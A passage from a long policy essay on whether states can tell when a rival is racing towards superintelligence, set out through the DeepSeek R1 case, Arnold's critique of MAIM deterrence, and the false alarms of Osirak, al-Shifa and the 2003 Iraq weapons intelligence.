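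Published models and papers are the best evidence of what a developer can do, because outsiders can download the models and test them. But companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Chan describes free release as a Chinese strategy for winning users, so outsiders can learn little from it about whether a company is racing to superintelligence. High test scores can also mislead, because a developer can train its model on the output of a stronger one (distillation) and so match abilities it could not have developed alone. Patel and colleagues add that DeepSeek left out of its comparisons the tests on which R1 did not lead.

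Omissions are also hard to interpret. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that developers seldom disclose the chips behind their models. The first R1 paper omitted how much computing DeepSeek had used, and Patel and colleagues took this as an attempt to hide a large number of chips. DeepSeek later published a small figure. Patel and colleagues may still be right, since they also count the computing needed to prepare training data, but the omission was weak evidence of a large project.

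Hiring and staff movements give outsiders clues about what a company wants to do. DeepSeek recruited at leading Chinese universities, allegedly offered promising candidates over $1.3 million, and advertised unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. This would be consistent with a secret race, but also with ordinary competition for scarce engineers. After January 2025 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely disappeared from public view. He might have been working on a secret project or avoiding journalists.

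Espionage may not resolve these ambiguities, because the internal documents a spy can read contain boasts and second-hand information. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited Nvidia records to argue that its engineers had helped DeepSeek train V3 efficiently. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military* credit "optimised co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and give a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Both the phrase and the number are in DeepSeek's public report. The records may well show that Nvidia's engineers helped, but the quoted passages add nothing about V3's efficiency to what DeepSeek had already published.

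### Why training and serving look alike

Developers can train a model and serve customers at the same site, with the same chips, cooling and power supply. In a training run, thousands of chips typically process data together and pause to update the model, whereas chips serving customers handle many separate requests. Overhead images of the roof don't show this difference.

Reasoning models further blur the difference between training a model and running it for customers. At each step in one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek gave the model a batch of questions and had it write many answers to each. DeepSeek then scored the answers and adjusted the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Epoch AI assumes, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that each step used about 1,024 questions with 64 answers to each. With some 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per answer, the model would have written about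 two trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half the computation in this stage went into writing answers, which the model also does for customers.

Measurements taken on site can distinguish training from running finished models. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) did this with physical signals from working chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used data from inside the machines and made no errors on new, undisguised runs when its software had already been trained on data from the same type of chip. Satellites cannot collect these signals, so rivals would need access to the site, through an agreement or an agent, to use either method.

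### Arnold's four problems

The MAIM paper acknowledges that states must distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could do so accurately and in time, and describes four problems with observing a rival.

The first is that chips, compute and data centres may be poor proxies for progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data can matter as much. In Arnold's hypothetical example of a resulting false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate.

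The example is hypothetical, but Chan's testimony makes it plausible. He says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services rather than achieve AGI. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about the United States. In April 2026, Chan estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, and three of them run the largest American cloud businesses.

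R1 is Arnold's main evidence that proxies fail, since DeepSeek built it with much less infrastructure than American developers were using. The case is a little weaker than he suggests, because DeepSeek owned far more chips than it used for V3. But R1 still supports his recommendation to watch algorithms, since an analyst who read DeepSeek's papers would have learned more than one who only counted its chips.

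The second problem Arnold raises is speed. A developer might make a breakthrough before its rivals can get a clear picture of it, so a frightened government would have to choose between attacking and waiting for better evidence. Each side might also expect the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Both governments could then act out of fear of what the other's analysts might conclude, even if neither project was close to superintelligence.

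The third problem is that development is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, several with more than one site, and others in allied countries. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek's chips were also in several places.

The fourth is that espionage can itself provoke a rival, because a state that breaks into a laboratory's network to monitor progress can use the same access to steal the technology. The victim tightens security, which leaves the spying state with less information than before. Arnold also expects states to release false information that understates their progress. He thinks American developers are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so China may be better informed and the United States more prone to false alarms.

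### What the reply answers

Besides blaming the race itself for the risk of mistaken attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja make some arguments that bear directly on Arnold's problems.

Their best answer is to the problem of speed. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. This is a forecast, and the record so far suggests that months may not be enough. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, and American agencies apparently had not warned policymakers. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) found that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models came out. Classified assessments may be faster, but anyone could download these models.

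Their answer on dispersal is that frontier training still needs huge data centres. That holds for now, even if the researchers work in many places. But small teams elsewhere can develop new methods that might reduce the hardware a dangerous project needs. The original MAIM paper suggests using AI-assisted verification once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that such tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

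Hendrycks and Khoja argue that espionage under MAIM would add little provocation, because intelligence services spy on rivals even when the stakes are low. That may be true of monitoring alone, but they also expect military cyber units to prepare attacks on AI data centres. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to watch, steal or sabotage, and under MAIM it would have more reason to suspect sabotage.

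They say little about poor proxies. They list measures such as location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which states would have to agree on. These could reveal where chips are and perhaps how they are being used, but not necessarily whether a developer has found a much more efficient algorithm. Arnold's objection about proxies therefore stands, and it is the one the R1 episode illustrates most directly.

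### Relying on the developer's word

Two developments since Arnold wrote in August 2025 have made AI projects harder to observe from outside. AI developers now report that AI does a growing share of their research, and some keep strong models unreleased. Outsiders know about both mainly from the developers' own statements.

A claim that AI does a certain share of a company's research could refer to the code AI writes, the experiments it runs or the decisions it makes about what to try next. The company chooses the measure and usually does the measuring. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, so a foreign government could read a rising percentage as progress towards the point where it ought to attack, and satellite images would not help it check the figure.

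Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Large claims impress investors, recruits and officials, while modest ones attract less regulation and, if sabotage becomes a real threat, lower the risk of being attacked. An analyst therefore cannot discount every claim by the same amount. A rival may mistake an exaggerated claim for a real advance, or miss progress that a company has kept quiet.

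Hendrycks and Khoja rely on such statements themselves. They argue that most frontier AI companies are planning for AI systems that design their successors, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how quickly research might then advance. The quotations describe what might happen, not a project already under way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong. That gives states good reason to prepare but little reason to attack, though a government that fears a catastrophic loss could still decide to attack because of a boast.

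The check that worked best with R1 is impossible until a model is released. Epoch AI could test DeepSeek's cost claims because the company had published the model's design, and anyone could try R1. Before a release, outsiders may have only rival claims. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek had not shown the model to American chipmakers, and the official expected the company to claim it had used Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

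The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips before releasing the model. This may be right, but it makes the accusation hard to disprove. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a company used banned chips. If a model trained on banned chips would lack traces 20% of the time, and a model trained without them would lack traces 95% of the time, finding no traces lowers the probability that the company used them to about 17%. If the company is good at removing traces, so that a model trained on banned chips would lack them 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 49%.

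Traces of a chip in an AI model also do not prove where the chip is. In November 2026 researchers reported signs of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), which suggests that Chinese firms may be using data centres overseas. If so, an American agency that took the traces as proof of a hidden site in China could search for a data centre that does not exist.

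## Osirak 1981 and al-Shifa 1998: strikes on suspected weapons plants

Analysts often cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Intelligence services had similar trouble telling civilian from military uses of older technologies, and governments sometimes attacked while the question was still unresolved. In June 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, fearing that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a medicine factory in Sudan because the CIA had linked it to nerve gas.

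### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1969. By 1971 its leaders were considering a bomb anyway, partly because they feared Israel had one. As Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), they asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller one, together known as Osirak. The larger reactor sat in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves few spare neutrons for turning uranium into plutonium.

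Israel had good reason to suspect Iraq's motives. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In the late 1970s Israeli officials complained of a secret weapons programme. They estimated that the reactor could yield about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms.

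Israel tried covert sabotage first. Its agents filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, and in April 1979 they set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse that damaged the reactor cores before France could ship them to Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi programme. None of this stopped the project. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it began operating. The raid was preventive, because Iraq had not yet made any plutonium there. The move from covert sabotage to an open strike resembles the escalation ladder that MAIM's proponents describe.

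### Could it have made a bomb?

Several governments estimated how much plutonium Iraq could have produced at Osirak. The last column below divides 5 kilograms by each estimated rate to show how long producing that much would take.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq (1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
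| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |

These estimates differ by a factor of eight, although the reactor's design was not secret. The CIA thought Iraq could raise output to 10 kilograms by surrounding the core with uranium, but doubted it could do this unnoticed. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

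Evading the safeguards at Osirak would not have been easy. French technicians were on site all the time and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit every two to four weeks. Making one bomb's worth of plutonium would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. France was also trying to replace the original fuel, uranium enriched to 93%, with a new fuel enriched to 7%, which was less suitable for making plutonium and useless as bomb material. Iraq at first refused, and France sent about 12 kilograms of the 93% uranium in 1980.

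After the raid, former IAEA official Roger Richter and others argued that the inspections could have failed. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for some months in 1980, saying an Iranian air raid had made the building unsafe. A wartime blackout could have blinded cameras, and Iraqi staff could have worked between visits. Research reactors also normally move irradiated samples in and out, so the movements alone would not have proved anything. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout the 1980 gap, that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, and that extra fuel consumption would have revealed any cheating.

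Reiter has the stronger argument, but only because outsiders had daily access and controlled the fuel. Much of the work needed to make plutonium would have looked like research except for its scale, which an analyst could not have measured from satellite photographs alone.

Iraqi scientists later gave conflicting accounts. Imad Khadduri called the idea of making bomb plutonium at Osirak "delusional". Khidhir Hamza and David Albright wrote in a 1998 article that Iraqis had expected to evade the inspectors, but in 2003 Hamza conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor". The claim that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb also comes from Hamza, in his memoir. Albright, a former weapons inspector, came to think that Hamza exaggerated.

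Historians disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme for Israel to stop. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel may have been right about what Saddam wanted but raised a false alarm about what his scientists were doing.

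### A larger programme out of sight

After the raid Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. An article from the Modern War Institute describes a tenfold increase in both. These increases don't prove that the raid caused all the growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have expanded its programme anyway. Saddam's conversations with Jafar are better evidence of the raid's effect.

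Iraq also hid the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, hide heat from reconnaissance, and fit walls that would blow away and leave the structure standing. According to the Duelfer Report, an American study of Iraq's weapons quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the loss of the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

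Before the raid, French technicians reported daily on the reactor that worried Israel most. Afterwards, nobody outside Iraq was watching the nuclear work that mattered. Iraq also used the raid to pretend that its nuclear ambitions had ended, which made its continuing work more likely to go undetected. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that such attacks can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

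By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans to build 1,000 in secret. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed it ended the programme.

### The case that the raid worked

Many officials still judged the raid a success. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council staff, argued that the raid won just enough time, since Saddam had no bomb in either of his wars and inspectors then kept him from getting one. Michael Eisenstadt, in *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military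 Action* (2004), also treats it as a success, though he considers it riskier than people remember and hard to repeat against Iran.

Jeremy Tamsett made the most detailed case, arguing that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, where it met supply and engineering problems it could not solve. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Reiter answers that Tamsett put the reactor's output at 25 kilograms a year, about three times Israel's own estimate, and that France would have cut off the fuel anyway. Iraq had also not mastered parts of bomb design that it would have needed with either material, such as the explosive lenses that compress the core. Reiter therefore doubts that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

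*Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concludes that the strike devastated Iraq's programme but also hardened Saddam's wish for nuclear weapons. That is probably the fairest summary of the effects, but it does not make the raid a good bet. Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later. It got no further largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which no Israeli planner could have counted on in 1981.

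The raid also exposes a gap in the simple rule for when to attack. That rule charges the attacker C for hitting a harmless project and assumes that the harmless project stays harmless. Suppose instead that a mistaken attack drives the target to start a real and hidden project with probability s. The expected loss from a mistaken attack is then C + sL, and attacking pays only when:

p > (C + sL) / (C + sL + L)

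If L is ten times C and s is 30%, the threshold rises from 9% to about 29%. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, an alarm was right 27% of the time, which is enough to justify an attack at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

### The missiles that hit al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) describes how President Bill Clinton's advisers soon agreed to fire cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan, then debated adding targets in Sudan, where bin Laden had lived until 1996. They considered al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, and a tannery they believed he owned. Clinton dropped the tannery because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. The missiles destroyed al-Shifa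 on 20 August, killing one employee and wounding about ten others.

A senior intelligence official told reporters that the United States knew "with high confidence" that the al-Shifa plant produced a chemical used only to make VX, a nerve agent. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time of the strike, reprinted the briefing in The New York Review of Books in 2001. Their article is the fullest defence of the strike by insiders. They concede that officials overstated the case at first by saying that al-Shifa was involved in making chemical weapons, when the intelligence showed only that the chemical was present.

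The CIA knew that al-Shifa made medicines, but according to Benjamin and Simon, this information never reached cabinet officials or Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, who had been calling it simply a chemical plant. It was the largest pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, with more than 300 workers, and schoolchildren toured it to watch the staff bottle medicines. A British engineer who had managed technical work during its construction said it was neither secret nor heavily guarded. These facts did not clear al-Shifa, because a working medicine factory can still hide a weapons line, as some Iraqi plants had done, but they did mean that pipes, tanks and chemical deliveries there did not prove it was making weapons.

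The Los Angeles Times (1998) found that earlier intelligence reports of Sudanese chemical weapons had concerned mustard gas, which is far less deadly than VX, and several suspected sites other than al-Shifa.

### The soil sample

The main physical evidence against al-Shifa was a soil sample that a CIA operative had collected near the plant. One laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical formed late in one method of making VX. The CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount.

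Critics doubted the evidence partly because only one man had handled the sample in Sudan and only one laboratory had analysed it. They also said that EMPTA could have other uses, for example in fungicides, although no one has documented a commercial product that contains it. Finding EMPTA outside the plant also did not show that anyone had made it inside, since someone might have stored it there or driven it past. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought that there was no plausible innocent explanation for EMPTA at that location, but added that the intelligence did not show what part, if any, al-Shifa had played in a VX programme.

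Pillar also noted that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan had contained no EMPTA. This makes it less likely that the laboratory was finding the chemical in every sample. But each extra site tested also made a false positive somewhere more likely, as with repeated checks on data centres. The CIA did not publish the number of sites or the error rate.

Salah Idris, the plant's owner, commissioned tests. Maureen Rouhi reported in *Analytical credibility* (1999) that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance it breaks down into, in any sample from the ruins. The absence of EMPTA meant little, because it decays quickly. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% of it after five days. The absence of EMPA is stronger evidence, because EMPA probably survives for years. British scientists had found a very similar residue of the nerve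 agent sarin in a Kurdish village four years after an attack.

The same decay test also casts doubt on the CIA's result. The agency's laboratory reportedly analysed the sample a month after the operative collected it. If EMPTA kept breaking down as fast as it did in the test, less than one part in ten billion would have remained by then. It might have decayed far more slowly in a cold or sealed sample, but the CIA did not explain how it had stored the soil.

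Benjamin rejected the owner's tests in a 2002 exchange of letters with Eric Reeves, a critic of the strike, in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that Idris was suing the United States, that the tests came months after firefighters' water and seasonal rain had washed the site, and that Thomas Tullius, the chemist who reported the findings, had never been to Sudan or published his results. These are fair objections, though water would have had to remove a persistent residue from every spot sampled. The United States could have answered them by releasing part of its own sample, but according to Human Rights Watch, it refused to allow an independent analysis.

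### Iraq, bin Laden and the owner

Officials also said that Iraqi weapons scientists had links to al-Shifa, and Iraq was the only country known to use EMPTA to make VX. UN weapons inspectors had noticed the connection independently. David Kay, a former inspector, said that "most people suspect" Iraq might have helped to build the plant. Iraq had also signed a $199,000 contract to buy veterinary medicine from al-Shifa under a UN programme, which gave Iraqi officials an ordinary reason to deal with it. Some of the contacts may have concerned weapons, but the public evidence does not show that any did.

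The link between al-Shifa and bin Laden was indirect. He had given money to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which American officials believed owned the plant. Even if both claims were true, his money might have paid for something else. The Treasury froze the assets of Idris, the plant's listed owner, and released them some months later when he sued. Officials said that defending the freeze in court would have exposed their sources, so the release was not necessarily the admission of error that many people took it to be.

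Private investigators at Kroll Associates found no evidence tying Idris or the plant to terrorism, according to The Independent's *Factory bombed by US was not terror plant* (1999). Kroll was working for Idris's lawyers, so its report warrants some of the same suspicion as his soil tests.

American sources in Sudan were poor. According to Representative Ed Whitfield (1998) in *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, which drew on reporting by Tim Weiner and James Risen of The New York Times, the United States had pulled its spies out of Sudan more than two years earlier. In January 1996, the CIA withdrew over 100 reports about threats there because an outside source had fabricated them. Whitfield was a Republican attacking a Democratic president, but the withdrawn reports are relevant regardless.

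The best later evidence supporting the strike came from Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member who testified at the embassy bombing trial in 2001. He said al-Qaeda had tried to help the Sudanese government make chemical weapons in about 1993. But he placed the work at Hilat Koko, a Khartoum neighbourhood a few miles from al-Shifa, and he was repeating what others had told him. Benjamin and Simon think both sites were probably involved, but they acknowledge that the United States may have attacked the wrong building.

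### Doubts inside the government

Mary McCarthy, the National Security Council's senior director for intelligence, initially warned Berger that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. She also called the link between bin Laden and al-Shifa uncertain. Attorney General Janet Reno worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once and later said the "premise kept shifting".

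Other officials were more confident than their evidence justified. Two days before the embassy bombings, White House counterterrorism staff wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". Senior State Department officials believed they had reached a similar conclusion independently. The 9/11 Commission judged that both groups were probably relying on the same report, in which case the second conclusion did not corroborate the first.

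Berger told the commission that he had imagined deciding against the strike and then seeing nerve gas released in the New York subway two weeks later. Officials remembered the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and bin Laden had reportedly spoken of wanting at least 10,000 casualties. In the decision rule, McCarthy's doubts were about the probability p, but Berger was imagining a loss L so large that those doubts would hardly matter.

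The Clinton administration called the al-Shifa strike pre-emption, but Pillar says that the intelligence pointed to no specific plan by bin Laden to use chemicals. A factory cannot be moved overnight, so Washington might have had time to watch the site for longer, take a second soil sample or demand an inspection. Reeves argued that attacking a factory in a capital city required compelling evidence that the United States could show the world. Benjamin replied that Clinton could not wait for courtroom evidence that might never exist while others made or deployed chemical weapons. His reply answers the demand for proof, but it does not explain why Washington could not have taken a second soil sample first.

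Doubts continued after the strike. According to Risen, State Department analysts told Assistant Secretary Phyllis Oakley that the evidence was inadequate, and a search found nothing they had missed. But National Security Council staff reviewed the CIA's assessment in April 2000 and judged it valid, in a memo McCarthy co-signed. Clinton, Vice-President Al Gore, Berger, the CIA director George Tenet and the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke all defended the decision to the 9/11 Commission, citing the soil sample. Former defence secretary William Cohen said intelligence officials had told him "it never gets better than this" for such a target. The commission wrote that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

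An inspection might have produced evidence. Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Clinton in September 1998 to support a UN inspection of al-Shifa and other suspected sites in Sudan. Sudan asked the Security Council for one, but the United States opposed it and the Council did not take up the matter, according to Human Rights Watch. Sudan later appeared to drop the request in pursuit of better relations.

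### Deaths from lost medicine

Al-Shifa reportedly supplied 50 to 60% of Sudan's medicines, including treatments for malaria and tuberculosis and a drug for livestock parasites. Werner Daum, the German ambassador to Sudan at the time, wrote in 2001 that "several tens of thousands of deaths" was a reasonable guess at the toll from losing these medicines.

The estimated death toll from the loss of al-Shifa's medicines is a guess, because nobody appears to have counted the patients who went without a drug or compared deaths before and after the strike. A proper estimate would have to account for how quickly imports replaced the lost medicines and how many patients would have died anyway, in a country with a civil war and a famine. The claim that the plant made 50 to 60% of Sudan's medicines comes from press reports, and Benjamin and Simon call most accounts of its output incomplete or anecdotal.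 The plant had also opened only thirteen months before the strike, so Sudan had recently obtained its medicines in other ways. That makes a long shortage less likely, though its old suppliers may not have been able to return at once.

The strike may also have caused deaths by interrupting aid. Human Rights Watch told Clinton that relief agencies had postponed many projects after the strike, including one in an area where more than fifty people were dying each day. Some agencies had evacuated American staff who feared retaliation. Benjamin says that Sudan's government did not block aid. That may be true, but agencies suspended work themselves. The fifty deaths a day were already occurring, so that figure does not measure how many deaths the strike caused.

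The true death toll could be close to one, the employee killed on the night, or many thousands higher. Benjamin and Simon accept that the United States should have offered to replace the lost medicines, but it did not. An attacker that had taken the factory's ordinary work seriously could have arranged supplies in advance, which would have reduced the harm if its suspicions were wrong.

The 9/11 Commission thinks the failure to kill bin Laden, the partisan scandal around Clinton and the weak al-Shifa evidence probably had a cumulative effect on later decisions about using force against him. Berger said he did not feel constrained. If the commission is right, a possible false alarm in 1998 made the United States slower to act on later warnings about a group that really was planning mass murder.

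## Iraq 2003: a war over weapons that did not exist

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying again to build a nuclear one. He had destroyed his stocks in or soon after 1991 and had not revived the nuclear programme. The invasion was preventive. American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was holding off on attacking the United States for the time being, to avoid giving Washington a stronger cause for war.

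The physical evidence against al-Shifa consisted largely of one soil sample. For Iraq, the agencies had satellite photographs, defectors, samples of goods Iraq had tried to buy and seven years of records from UN inspectors, yet they were wrong on a much larger scale.

### What the agencies claimed

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. They issued the classified estimate on 1 October.

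The agencies rated their confidence in their main conclusions as high, moderate or low, based on how good they thought the evidence was. The table compares the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the Iraq Survey Group had over 1,200 British and American specialists who could go anywhere they wanted.

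| Subject | US agencies, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is restarting its programme and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | Iraq made no attempt to restart after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has weapons (high confidence) and mobile plants to make more | Iraq destroyed its weapons and probably its bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, and had no mobile plants |
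| Chemical | Iraq has weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, and has resumed production | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's 150-kilometre limit, and up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | The first claim was right, but Iraq had no Scuds after 1991 |
| Drones | Iraq probably intends them to deliver biological agents | Iraq wanted them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

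The survey group found that Saddam hoped to resume chemical work once the UN lifted its sanctions. David Kay, the former inspector who first led the group, found no weapons but reported a network of secret laboratories with equipment suitable for weapons research.

President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. It told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments, the Arms Control Association reported. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in March 2005, traced the main claims back to their sources.

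### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and a shipment seized abroad gave them samples to test. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Analysts at the Energy Department, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, believed the tubes were for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

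The aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy had the same dimensions and alloy as the ones it had used in a rocket in 1996, when it declared them to inspectors. Fourteen countries had made rockets from the alloy. The tubes were too narrow for centrifuges, and their walls were too thick. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many.

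The CIA gained confidence from the Army's experts on conventional weapons, the National Ground Intelligence Center, who called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes. But the center's two main rocket analysts had not compared the tubes with the Nasser 81 rocket. They did not know its dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001.

The CIA should have stopped the claim in early September 2002, when one of its officers proposed getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts then interpreted other facts to fit this theory. They dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the tubes were a high priority, though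 an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube made to looser standards.

In the estimate, most agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, along with some other purchases, "compelling evidence" of renewed enrichment. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but still concluded from other signs, including reports about uranium from Africa, that the nuclear programme was restarting. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, rejected both the tube evidence and the conclusion. The government's own nuclear specialists had dismissed the main evidence, but an official who counted dissents from the conclusion would have found only one, from INR.

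The public learned even less about the dispute. Three days after the estimate, the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), in which it wrote that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes could work in centrifuges. Both points were defensible, since the Energy Department granted that the tubes could work and INR thought Saddam still wanted a bomb. But the experts disagreed about what Iraq meant to do with these tubes. The CIA mentioned that some specialists expected a conventional use, but not that the Energy Department's specialists were among them.

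After the war the survey group asked why Iraq had demanded such precise tubes for a simple rocket. Some engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to improve accuracy, and others wanted to look effective or feared that their superiors would blame them for bad parts. The explanation is imperfect, because Iraq had also accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rocket. Still, few analysts abroad would have guessed that the engineers' fear of blame was part of the reason for the specifications.

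### The source called Curveball

Until 2000 the agencies thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. In 2002 they said that it had them, largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and whom American officials code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq had built mobile plants for making biological agents to evade inspectors. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports based on what he said.

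Defense HUMINT did not try to check who Curveball was or whether he could have known what he reported. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they had been a "conduit" and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. Analysts could judge whether the plants he described were technically plausible, but he was a chemical engineer and could have invented plausible ones.

Warnings accumulated over the next two years. In May 2000 an American officer met Curveball and noticed that he was hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 the Germans described him as "out of control" and could not find him. Satellite photographs that year showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used at one site, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service said that parts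 of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his story. That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making it up.

The agencies attributed the estimate's claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, who provided one report each. Defense HUMINT had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts began to use it again in July.

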